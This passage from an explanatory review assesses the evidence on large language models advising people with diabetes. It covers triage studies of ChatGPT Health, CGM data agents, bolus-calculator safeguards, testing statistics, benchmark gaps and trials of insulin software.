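When given the test results, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in 11 of the 16 versions. In the other five it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, even though it had recognised the danger. In one of these replies it called the results "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" (DKA). In another it noted that DKA can progress and told the patient to seek emergency care sooner if they kept vomiting.

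All five replies cited normal findings as reassuring, such as potassium, creatinine (a measure of kidney function), oxygen or vital signs. These findings describe the patient's condition at that moment, but the urgency comes from what will probably happen by the next morning without treatment. The messages without test results contained fewer normal findings, and ChatGPT Health sent that patient to the emergency department all 16 times. Including normal results may therefore have made the advice worse, though 16 versions of one case are weak evidence for this. Four of the five slow replies were to a Black patient, but the study found no significant effect of race overall, and five replies are too few to show one.

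### What the 52% is made of

The headline figure comes from cases of two illnesses. Of the 33 replies in which ChatGPT Health rated an emergency too low, 28 were about a patient with worsening asthma and 5 were about DKA. Its failure rate for DKA was 16%, which is still bad for a condition that can kill.

News reports missed this distinction. Healthcare Brew (2026) wrote that the chatbot hadn't told patients with DKA or worsening asthma to go to hospital, but 27 of the 32 replies about DKA had told them to go. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, described one patient with both DKA and impending respiratory failure, but the breathing problem was from the asthma case.

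In the peer review file published with the study, a reviewer worried about the small number of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by adding four textbook ones: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. All 128 of ChatGPT Health's replies to these cases were correct. Counting them with the original 64 would cut the share of missed emergencies to 17%. The reviewer also objected that the 16 versions had barely changed the answers, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

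OpenAI objected to the test's format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. That is a fair description of the product, and the test did forbid such questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued in their paper that real patients would be unlikely to get better advice, because the test cases were complete and well organised, whereas real patients leave things out.

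Talking with a chatbot doesn't reliably solve the problem, at least with older models. Riddle also covers an Oxford study in which members of the public discussed made-up medical scenarios with chatbots. Only 43% then chose the right next step. Andrew Bean, one of the researchers, said people don't know what they should tell the model. OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns.

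### The same cases on newer models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six models on the original 60 cases: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic version of each case, without the remarks that could sway the answer or the obstacles to care. They also had each message rewritten the way a patient would write it, with the same facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. The models answered the rewritten messages either in ordinary prose or with a single letter.

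The table shows how many of 12 replies (two from each model) sent the patient to the emergency department. Two language models graded the prose answers, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

| Case | Original message, letter | Patient's style, prose | Patient's style, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKA with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
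| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Emergencies rated too low | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The fair comparison for the 17% is 25%, not the original 52%, because ChatGPT Health had rated one emergency too low on the same four basic messages.

The models appear to do much worse on DKA when they answer in prose, but their answers were more sensible than the scores. They typically said that the symptoms looked like DKA and that the patient should check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check them. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded such answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". In a further run, which kept the original wording but no longer required a letter as the answer, one grader counted one of six answers to this case as an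 emergency referral and the other counted five.

A doctor who reviewed a sample of the prose answers judged advice of this kind safe, but its safety depends on the patient having ketone strips at home and doing the check. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question the case itself, because someone who already has type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading available. A message with symptoms alone is more typical of someone who doesn't yet know they have diabetes.

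Everyday wording alone did not make the models worse. Across all 60 cases, they chose an acceptable level of urgency 84% of the time for the rewritten messages with a letter, compared with 82% for the originals. This only partly weakens the argument that ChatGPT Health would do no better with real patients, because the rewrites kept every fact, while real patients leave some out.

The retest is less reassuring about DKA than the rows of twelves suggest. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 original versions of the symptoms-only case on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in all eight versions without a remark that might sway the model, but in only one of the eight that included such a remark. People who feel ill often mention that a partner thinks it's just a stomach bug, so this weakness could easily affect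 patients at home. A patient can avoid it by giving the symptoms and readings without anyone's opinion of them.

Asking a model to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient must be seen had mixed results. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of urgency in 90% of the rewritten cases, up from 87% when it simply picked a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 82% to 67%. The researchers ran this test only once per case.

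The researchers used the models through programming interfaces because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so none of these results comes from ChatGPT Health itself. OpenAI has since changed its models. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. That is the company's own assessment, and rerunning all 16 versions of the DKA case would be a simple way to test it.

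### Cases with several causes

The model that gave the slow replies about DKA had knowledge of the condition. Other tests also suggest that language models have more knowledge of diabetes than they can apply to a particular patient, although this evidence is weaker than it appears from the scores.

In *T2D-Bench*, Farahani, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on 100 invented cases of type 2 diabetes. Both models passed all 46 cases that depended on a fixed rule, such as the glucose level at which doctors diagnose diabetes or the level of kidney function at which a patient must not take metformin, a common diabetes tablet. GPT-4o passed 21 of the 24 cases in which a single habit affected glucose, and GPT-4o-mini passed 19. Both models failed all 30 cases that involved two habits, such as poor sleep and a sugary diet.

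The test behind the score of 0 out of 30 used a program to check whether each answer contained a required set of labels for the steps between cause and effect. It didn't grade whether the advice was right. In one case, a patient with a fasting glucose of 128 mg/dL slept too little and ate a lot of sugar. GPT-4o-mini answered that sugar raises glucose, that short sleep harms metabolism and that the patient should change their diet first. Farahani and colleagues accept that this answer is clinically plausible, but it failed because it left out steps such as the rise in the stress hormone cortisol after short sleep.

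When the program told the models which labels were missing, they added them and passed every case. In the example, GPT-4o-mini also changed its advice, from putting diet first to tackling sleep and sugar together. Nobody established which advice was better for the patient, so the perfect score shows that the models could supply an explanation on request, but not whether they had weighed the two causes correctly. Newer models might score differently, but the researchers tested none.

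Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, also did better on knowledge than on cases when endocrinologists graded it. It was 80% accurate on 30 general questions about managing diabetes, but its decisions in five fictional cases averaged only 4.4 out of 7. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and five cases is a very small sample. The graders gave their highest marks to its emotional support, with 6.2 out of 7 for empathy, so patients can't take a caring tone as a sign that the model has judged the danger correctly.

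## Systems that leave the calculation to tested software

Many of the errors in calculating figures and counting lows arose because the model had to choose a definition, recall a formula or write a new program for each question. Developers can take over those jobs through function calling. They write and test a set of functions in advance, each of which does one calculation, and give the model a list of the functions and the inputs each one needs. When a user asks a question, the model writes a short structured request, such as "time in range, 6 to 7 January". An ordinary program runs the function, and the model puts the result into words.

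The definitions are then part of the code, so the same request always gives the same figure. The model can still call the wrong function or pass it the wrong dates, in which case the figure will be calculated correctly but won't answer the user's question.

### One question in CGM-Agent

Cui and colleagues' CGM-Agent answers questions about a person's glucose record in three stages. Suppose that on Wednesday 10 January 2024 a user asks for their time in range "last weekend".

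1. The first stage decides whether glucose readings alone can answer the question. Here they can. It then rewrites the question with exact dates, 6 and 7 January, and adds a request for wear time, the share of expected readings that the sensor delivered.
2. The second stage turns the rewritten question into function calls. One function counts the readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL on those dates and another calculates wear time. Both run on the user's own device, and the results carry a flag if wear time is below 70%.
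3. The third stage writes the reply. Its instructions are to give the figure, name the period it covers and, where useful, compare the figure with the recommended target.

The model receives the results but not the readings. This protects the user's privacy and means the model has no raw numbers to misread. The function that counts lows always applies the 15-minute rule.

If someone asks whether splitting their boluses would reduce their total insulin, the first stage determines that the answer needs insulin records, so the system skips the calculation and explains what is missing. It also does not identify readings that were probably sensor errors, so a compression low still counts as a low in its figures.

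Questions about meals and exercise are harder to classify, because the glucose record contains neither. CGM-Agent answers some of them by using a time window or rapid changes in glucose. In one example, a user asks how long after eating their glucose rises. The reply describes a rise of 30.6 mg/dL in 15 minutes that began at 9:37 one morning, then gives a general range of 15 to 60 minutes after food. The rise is reported correctly, but it doesn't answer the question because the system had no record of when the person ate.

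CGM-Agent deliberately gives no advice on insulin doses. In a small extension, Cui and colleagues added insulin and carbohydrate records and tested 132 further questions. Gemini 3.0 Flash got 99.8% of the values right. The questions covered daily totals and glucose in the hours after a dose or meal, not how much insulin to take next.

### What the scores measure

The main test had 4,180 questions about the records of 19 people. Cui and colleagues generated 2,470 of them from templates with exact dates. They produced the other 1,710 by varying the people, dates and thresholds in 30 questions that three CGM users had suggested. A value counted as correct if it was within 1% of the reference.

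| Model | Values correct, template questions | Values correct, user-derived questions | Expected results requested, user-derived questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 94% | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94% | 86% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 82% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 44% | 66% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 67% | Not reported | Not reported |

The last column makes the 88% less impressive. Gemini 3.0 Pro requested only 62% of the results in the answer key, so the 88% apparently covers just the values it returned. A reply could leave out half of what the user wanted without lowering that score. The 88% also excludes the 513 user-derived questions that glucose data can't answer.

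The answer key came from the same functions that the models used. It fairly tests whether a model chose the right function and dates, but it can't reveal a fault in a function, because the model's answer and the key would contain the same error. The researchers assessed the third stage's replies only for readability and did not report whether it copied the numbers correctly. Software could easily check this by comparing each number in a reply with the function's output.

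### Unclear questions

Many of the remaining errors came from questions with more than one reasonable meaning. "How was my blood glucose yesterday?" could call for time in range, a list of sharp falls or a chart, but only one of these was correct in the answer key. If the key defined the afternoon as noon to 5 p.m. and the model used 1 to 6 p.m., its answer was marked wrong. Some of these answers would have satisfied a user, so the scores somewhat understate how useful the system is.

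Cui and colleagues measured what the first stage contributes by removing it and giving Gemini 3.0 Pro the original question with the current date. Value accuracy fell from 88% to 82%. The F1 score, which is lower when the model omits expected results or requests unexpected ones, fell more, from 0.64 to 0.45. The model often left out necessary inputs or invented names for measures that the functions didn't offer.

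The system can also ask the user what they mean. In one test, another language model with access to the intended meaning played the user. It requested the standard deviation of glucose "around dawn". Without a follow-up question, the system interpreted this as 4 to 7 a.m. on every day of a two-month record. When the system asked, the simulated user specified 4 to 6 a.m. on a single date. On 63 ambiguous questions for each of four people, one follow-up question and answer raised average value accuracy from 85% to 89%. Real people may answer less clearly than the simulated user did.

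The first stage accepts answerable questions more reliably than it rejects unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted nearly every answerable question but, judging by its published scores, also accepted about one in eight of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5.2 accepted about one in four of the unanswerable questions, and Llama 4 Maverick about one in three.

The second stage also took about 83 seconds per question with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 100 with Gemini 3.0 Pro. That is acceptable for reviewing last month's glucose data but slow for someone with symptoms of low blood glucose.

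### An assistant that looks up guidance

Functions can supply figures but not explanations, so developers often use retrieval for the explanations. Software searches a collection of documents for passages similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo and colleagues combined functions with retrieval and compared the resulting system with six senior UK diabetes clinicians.

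The researchers built 12 cases, nine of type 1 diabetes and three of type 2, from real CGM records and invented patient descriptions. Fixed Python code calculated the summary figures. GPT-5.1 received these figures with the patient description, glucose charts and the two passages closest to the question. Its instructions were not to recommend starting a medicine, changing a dose or switching treatment, and to refer patients to their diabetes team when a pattern looked risky.

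In November 2025, the assistant answered 12 questions about each case, and a clinician answered the same questions. Three clinicians then rated every answer from 1 to 5 without being told who had written it, and nobody rated their own answers.

| Average rating | Assistant | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Actionability | 4.42 | 3.43 |
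| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 |

The assistant's answers scored higher than the clinicians' on all six dimensions, with the largest gap in empathy. They averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, although the researchers found no evidence that length explained the overall difference. The ratings were not truly blind, since the clinicians who rated the answers identified the writer correctly in 87.5% of the cases where they guessed. The raters agreed least on clinical accuracy. Agreement between individual raters there was 0.09, where 1 is perfect, so the accuracy scores are much less reliable than their two decimal places suggest.

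Raters flagged safety concerns about equally often for the assistant and the clinicians, with minor concerns in 9.3% and 9.7% of ratings respectively and major ones in 0.7% of each. The concerns differed in kind, though, judging by the few written comments. Of the 23 comments, 15 were about whether a patient qualified for a GLP-1 drug (a type of medicine for diabetes and weight loss) under National Health Service rules on body weight, and 13 of those concerned the assistant. In two more, raters questioned what the assistant had written about doses of acarbose, a diabetes tablet. The assistant evidently still discussed medicines at times, even though it was banned from recommending treatment.

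Retrieval may have contributed little. Guo and colleagues checked 24 of the assistant's answers against the top passage retrieved for each. The passage directly supported 8 answers, broadly fitted 7, was only weakly connected to 5 and had no clear connection to 4. The match was best for answers about interpreting glucose and worst for answers about devices, which the document collection hardly covered. The study did not test the assistant without retrieval, so the good ratings may be due more to GPT-5.1 itself, the detailed instructions and the figures calculated in advance.

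### Bolus calculators

Bolus calculators are a much older example of fixed code that does a risky calculation. They apply a dose formula to stored settings such as the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio and insulin sensitivity factor, and much of their code catches bad inputs.

The calculator in the mySugr app, an approved medical device in Europe, won't use a glucose value below 20 mg/dL (1.2 mmol/L), above 500 mg/dL (27.7 mmol/L) or more than 15 minutes old, according to mySugr's manual (2025). By default, the calculator recommends carbohydrate instead of insulin if glucose is under 70 mg/dL. Before seeing a dose, the user must confirm that they haven't injected insulin recently. Any dose over a set maximum, 25 units by default, requires an extra confirmation. The app also prompts users to review their settings every three months.

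The FDA (2026), the US regulator, cleared the MiniMed Go app in January. It works with the InPen insulin pen, which sends the app a record of each dose, so the user doesn't have to remember them. According to MiniMed's manual, the app gives an alert if a new dose exceeds the maximum, either alone or when added to recent doses. With a maximum of 10 units, a recommendation of 5 units soon after a dose of 6 would trigger the alert. If glucose is below 56 mg/dL (3.1 mmol/L), the app tells the user to eat fast-acting carbohydrate, whatever else they have entered. It also shows its arithmetic and rounds doses down to the nearest half unit.

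These checks don't show whether the settings suit the person. According to Innolitics' *MiniMed Go App* (2026), which reproduces the US clearance summary, the app accepts an ISF from 1 to 400 mg/dL per unit. It would accept the "typical" 50 that several models recommended, even from the AndroidAPS user whose ISF reached 163. For this reason, the clearance requires a clinician to provide the settings.

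The code also needs testing. Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, argued that dose calculators deserve particular scrutiny because errors in self-medication are a known cause of avoidable harm. The manufacturer of the BlueStar calculator simulated the possible combinations of inputs, including unlikely ones and sensor errors, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Testers can do this because the same inputs always produce the same dose, whereas no one can test every sentence a user might type to a chatbot.

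Evidence from daily use is encouraging but weak. *Clinical performance of Hedia Diabetes Assistant bolus calculator for diabetes management* (Pedersen, Østerskov and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,342 new users of a European calculator. An index of their risk of low glucose fell by 17% in 12 weeks, but the study had no control group, and only 41% of users still had data for that index at week 12.

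### When a model supplies the carbohydrate

A chatbot could pass its estimate of a meal's carbohydrate to a calculator like these. The calculator would use the right formula and the patient's own settings, but the dose would still depend on the chatbot's estimate. The table applies some of the errors from Diabettech's photograph study to a person with an ICR of 10, glucose at target and no insulin on board (IOB). It compares mySugr's default maximum with a personal maximum of 10 units.

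| Meal | Model's estimate | Correct dose | Calculated dose | Maximum of 25 units | Maximum of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese sandwich, 40 g | 28 g | 4.0 units | 2.8 units | No warning | No warning |
| Cheese sandwich, 40 g | 74 g | 4.0 units | 7.4 units | No warning | No warning |
| 34 g meal, worst answer | 147 g | 3.4 units | 14.7 units | No warning | Warning |
| Paella, highest answer | 484 g | Unknown | 48.4 units | Warning | Warning |

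The default maximum catches only the dose for the paella. It lets through 14.7 units for a meal that needs 3.4, an overdose that could kill. The lower maximum catches that overdose but not the 7.4 units for the sandwich, because 7.4 units is a normal dose for a larger meal. No maximum can catch a dose that is too small.

The error can also affect the next dose because mySugr, like the Omnipod, leaves insulin taken for food out of its active insulin. If a model overestimates the sandwich by 34 grams of carbohydrate, the app records the 3.4 extra units as insulin for food and does not count them as active, even though they are the insulin most likely to cause a low.

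People also misjudge carbohydrates without a chatbot. In a 30-day study of BlueStar with 27 users, the investigator attributed one of 13 episodes of hypoglycaemia to a wrong carbohydrate estimate.

The *AIDCare* prototype links photographs to a calculator in this way, but the user must first confirm the carbohydrate estimate. A user with the bread packet in front of them could correct 74 grams to 40, but one looking at a restaurant paella has little to compare the estimate with and would probably tap "confirm". The developers ran 400 trials on invented patient profiles to test whether the system received and processed the data, but did not test whether the carbohydrate estimates were right or whether users noticed errors.

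### Letting the model choose the dose

Some researchers instead let the model choose the dose and use fixed code to check it. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 212 simulated three-day tasks in type 1 diabetes, with events such as skipped meals, illness and pump failures. The simulated pump rejected commands that broke its rules on dose size, dose steps or the time between boluses. Claude Opus 5.5, which made one decision an hour, scored 73.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines time in a narrow glucose range, time with low glucose and glucose variability. OpenAPS, an established open-source algorithm that made a decision every 15 minutes, scored 71.2.

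A current model can therefore control simulated glucose slightly better than fixed rules on these tasks. The result doesn't show that the checks would make a bad decision safe, since a pump that accepts up to 10 units will accept 7 when the person needs 2. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* uses fixed rules that also depend on how fast glucose is changing. When glucose is already falling quickly, those rules could stop a correction that a simple maximum would allow.

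### Which safeguard catches which error

| Safeguard | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum checks | Readings left out of a range | Wrong dates, lost readings |
| Required IOB entry | Stacking on a known dose | Forgotten or unrecorded doses |
| Dose limits | Very large overdoses | Ordinary-sized overdoses, doses that are too small |
| Repeated queries | Answers that vary | The same mistake every time |
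| Checking cited readings | Invented values, wrong times | Wrong conclusions from correct readings |
| Refusal | Requests the system can't answer safely | Reworded requests, advice without a number |

Sum checks take almost no effort, and software can run them on every report. They matter most when a model writes its own code. In a system like CGM-Agent, where one function calculates all three shares, they will rarely find an error, and users gain more from checking the dates in the reply.

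Chatbots' advice to parents lacked warnings about active insulin, and the most direct fix is to require users to enter insulin on board (IOB). This works only if the form treats "none" and "don't know" as different answers. Otherwise, a parent who isn't sure whether a grandparent gave a bolus may enter zero, and the calculator will recommend a full correction. BlueStar makes the entry optional. Automatic records from a pen are better than memory, but MiniMed warns that its app misses any dose from another pen or a syringe unless the user adds it by hand.

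Dose limits protect best when they are set for the individual. A limit just above someone's largest usual dose will occasionally interrupt them, but it will stop far more errors than a default of 25 units. For a small child, a fatal dose might fall below that default and trigger no warning.

Repeating a query can reduce the danger or hide it, depending on how the errors are distributed. In the photograph study from Diabettech, 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers would have caused a dose error of more than 5 units. If every food had the same 12% risk and the errors all went in one direction, a user who asked five times and took the median answer would face an error that large only about 1.4% of the time. But the study had just five foods with good reference values. If all the bad answers concerned one of them, about 60% of the answers for that food would be wrong, and the median of five would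 be wrong 68% of the time. Repeating the query could then make the user more confident in an answer that was more likely to be wrong. A food label or a kitchen scale is a better check because its errors are unrelated to the model's.

Software can check the readings a model cites by looking up each time and value in the file. This would have exposed the misplaced readings in the April test of pump settings, but it would have helped little in the August test, where nearly all the quoted figures were correct and the advice still varied.

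Refusal is the right response when essential data are missing, provided that the system tells the user which data it needs and what to do in the meantime. A refusal that depends on instructions to a model can fail, as the assistant's remarks about medicines showed. A refusal written in code is more reliable because users cannot change it by arguing. For example, mySugr will not use a glucose value it has recorded as 20 minutes old, although the user can still enter the old number as a new reading.

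## Evidence and rules before patients rely on an assistant

A dose limit or a required field can work exactly as its developers intended and still protect nobody, for instance if users type in a guess to get past it. Developers learn this only by watching people use the system, but nobody should inject insulin on its advice until there is good reason to think the advice is safe. The sensible way out is to test in stages and expose patients to risk only late:

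1. Calculation tests with known answers show whether figures and doses come out right, including when someone repeats or rewords the question.
2. Tests on varied real records add gaps, sensor errors, missing meals and people with very different insulin needs.
3. User studies show how patients phrase their questions and what they would do with the replies. The cases are invented, so nobody takes a dose.
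4. In supervised use, a clinician sees the advice before a patient acts on it.
5. Randomised trials compare the health of patients who have the assistant with that of patients who don't.
6. Monitoring continues after release, and developers repeat the early tests after every model update.

Most LLM studies in diabetes belong to the first two stages. The US regulator, the FDA, outlined a similar sequence in an August 2026 discussion paper. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one of the middle steps, "shadow deployment", in which the system runs on real patients' data but nobody treating them sees the output. The FDA also wants developers to test the finished product instead of the underlying model. The two can behave differently, as when Claude's chat product omitted warnings about active insulin more often than Claude Opus 5.5 did through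 the programming interface.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an assistant gives dangerous insulin advice 1% of the time. The chance that it passes 300 independent tests without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone who sees 300 clean tests can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

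| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures a year at five insulin decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | About 180 |
| 300 | 1% | About 18 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every five or six years |

If an assistant fails 1% of the time, a person who uses it for five decisions a day has a 78% chance of at least one failure within a month. When an assistant has no failures in 300 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in those tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

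The arithmetic is only useful if the testers define a failure in advance. A dose that is 0.1 units off need not count as a failure. For someone with an ISF of 50 mg/dL per unit and a target of 110 mg/dL, a correction more than about 1.1 units too large would, in theory, take glucose below 54 mg/dL, so 1.1 units would be a reasonable threshold for this person. The threshold has to be much lower for a small child.

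The tests also have to be independent, and they often aren't. If 100 people make five decisions a day for six days, a study records 3,000 decisions. But an assistant that recommends a typical ISF will be wrong every time for a very sensitive person and roughly right every time for most others, so the study has only 100 independent tests of this kind of fault. Even if none of those 100 people gets bad advice, 3% of all users could still be getting it every day. Testing 300 rewordings of one parent's question has the same weakness.

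### What health-data benchmarks leave out

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't help if they are unlike the ones patients ask. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) examined eight benchmarks about people's own health data. Three concern diabetes: Healey and Kohane's 30 questions, the CGM-Agent test by Cui and colleagues, and DM-Bench.

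Of 27,801 questions sorted by type, 99.5% asked for data analysis, such as an average, a comparison or a link between two measures. Only 0.2% were about data quality, and requests for advice were rare. Only one of the eight benchmarks had questions about changes in a person's use of medicines. A model can therefore score well on most of the benchmarks without handling a missed or repeated dose.

The 99.5% figure is somewhat too high because the count leaves out DM-Bench, which includes tasks on decisions, planning and triage. DM-Bench is by far the largest of the eight, but its full set of questions isn't public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much of the sorting and agreed with human coders about 90% of the time, so shares below 1% are rough.

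The criticism of the benchmarks' question format is more serious. Real people are often vague and expect the assistant to ask what they mean, but the benchmarks that other researchers can reuse score a single reply. Some questions use "std" (standard deviation) where a patient would say "fluctuation". Another question, about how many days the user has slept for 519 minutes or less "today", makes no sense. A benchmark may also include a question about whether a sensor disconnected without testing whether the model allows for the gap in its next calculation.

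Mirhosseini and Sefidgar want tests of whether a system checks that it has the necessary data and, if not, tells the user how to get them. An equivalent test for a correction dose would omit the last bolus and check whether the model prompts the user for it. Their review excluded clinical tasks such as adjusting medication and did not assess whether the benchmarks establish safety, so tests of insulin dosing still need a similar review.

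### When people use the model themselves

The Oxford study in which only 43% of people chose the right next step is the best evidence on how people interact with models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

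| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one. The two groups were about equally good at choosing the next step.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of all conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. Choosing was hard because the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of the suggestions were right. When two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar words, a model told one to lie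 down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. For some conditions, models scored over 80% on exam questions, while people using them scored under 20% on scenarios. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with a language model playing the patient, scores were higher and only weakly related to those of real users. This weakens some of the more encouraging diabetes evidence, because a simulated user answered the follow-up question that improved CGM-Agent's accuracy, and the retest of the ketoacidosis case used messages that kept every fact.

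All three models date from 2024, and the scenarios were about seeking care, not about insulin. Someone who has had type 1 diabetes for years also knows more about it than a volunteer knows about an invented illness. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital doctor, concludes that patients should not currently use public LLMs for diagnosis or triage. Bean's results support his conclusion about diagnosis. They also show that these older models did not help people decide what to do next, but not that the models did worse than a web search.

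A diabetes version of the experiment would be cheap and put nobody at risk. Researchers could show volunteers a pump screen with a high reading and 2 units of insulin on board, let them consult a chatbot, and ask what dose they would take. They could then count how many people mention the insulin on board, how many chatbots ask about it, and how many people change their minds when warned.

### Trials of dose-adjustment software

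Randomised trials of insulin software already exist. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for them up to July 2026 and found seven. They describe none of the seven systems as using an LLM. Three were controllers for automated insulin delivery, which set doses without asking the user. The other four gave advice:

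| System | Patients | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNCDSS, machine learning | Type 2, in hospital, 5 days | Senior endocrinologists | Time in range 76.4% against 73.6% |
| ABC4D, learns from similar past meals | Type 1, injections, 12 weeks | Ordinary bolus calculator | Daytime time in range rose 0.1 points against 1.9 |
| PEPPER, same method plus alarms | Type 1, injections or pump, 12 weeks | Ordinary bolus calculator | Time in range 62.5% against 58.4% |
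| Alexa voice assistant, fixed rules | Type 2, at home, 8 weeks | Usual care | Fasting glucose fell 45.9 mg/dL against a rise of 23.0 |

None of the three differences in time in range was statistically significant. The iNCDSS study was designed only to show that the system was not meaningfully worse than the specialists, and it did.

ABC4D, a bolus calculator that adjusts its advice to the individual, is the closest precedent for a chatbot that advises on boluses. It caused no apparent harm, but it didn't improve glucose control compared with an ordinary calculator. Users accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and when they changed a dose they tended to cut it by more. Whether or not their caution was justified, a better formula can't help much if people don't trust its doses. The trial analysed only 33 people, so it could have missed a small benefit.

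Doctors using iNCDSS accepted 98.9% of its recommendations. The recommendations may have been excellent, or busy doctors may have stopped checking them. Supervision protects patients only if doctors catch bad advice, and an acceptance rate can't show whether they do unless we know how much of the advice was bad. Researchers could test this by including some deliberately wrong doses in simulated cases.

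The voice assistant had by far the largest effect. Patients told it their fasting glucose, and it applied clinician-approved rules for basal insulin. These patients reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while more than half of those in usual care had not reached it after 56. The assistant's arithmetic was very simple, and it probably did better because it adjusted doses more often, 7.3 times on average compared with 1.6 in usual care. The Stanford trial ran from March 2021 to December 2022, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, so it was almost over when ChatGPT came out.

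The study was also very small, since the shares of patients who reached glucose control, 81.3% and 25.0%, match 13 and 4 people out of 16. Nobody using the assistant had severe hypoglycaemia, but with 16 people the true risk over eight weeks could have been as high as 17%.

Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the systems consistently had favourable safety profiles, with no increase in severe hypoglycaemia or DKA. The trials were too small and short to detect a moderate increase in either, and one had only six participants. The review covers software that learned from data or followed approved rules, so it offers no evidence that an LLM can safely choose a dose.

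### Outcomes for a trial of an LLM assistant

A trial of an assistant that advises on insulin should report at least four outcomes. Time in range measures everyday benefit, and time below 54 mg/dL shows whether that benefit came with dangerous lows. The other two, severe hypoglycaemia and DKA, are the emergencies that patients and doctors most want to avoid.

A study that measures CGM outcomes needs far fewer people than one that counts emergencies. The next table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The rates are invented for illustration.

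| Outcome | Assumed difference between groups | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 65% against 70%, standard deviation 15 points | 140 |
| Severe hypoglycaemia within a year | 10% against 15% of people | 680 |
| DKA within a year | 3% against 4.5% of people | 2,500 |

A trial with 140 people in each group could therefore show that an assistant improves time in range and still miss a 50% increase in DKA. Time below 54 mg/dL gives an earlier warning about lows, but nothing on a CGM report gives a similar warning of DKA, because high glucose is common and usually doesn't lead to it. Regular ketone tests would help provide that warning.

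Patients with an assistant may do better simply because they look at their glucose more often. A trial that compares an LLM with no assistance can't separate that effect from the quality of the advice. A comparison with an ordinary bolus calculator, the control used in the ABC4D and PEPPER trials, is more informative, though it makes a benefit harder to show.

### Monitoring and model updates

Rare failures will mostly appear after release, when far more people use the system. If a thousand users each make five decisions a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means five failures a day, more than most trials would record in total. Reviewers who read 100 of the 5,000 daily conversations would find a failure about once in ten days. Software could find more by checking the CGM for readings below 54 mg/dL in the hours after each recommended dose, then sending those cases to a clinician.

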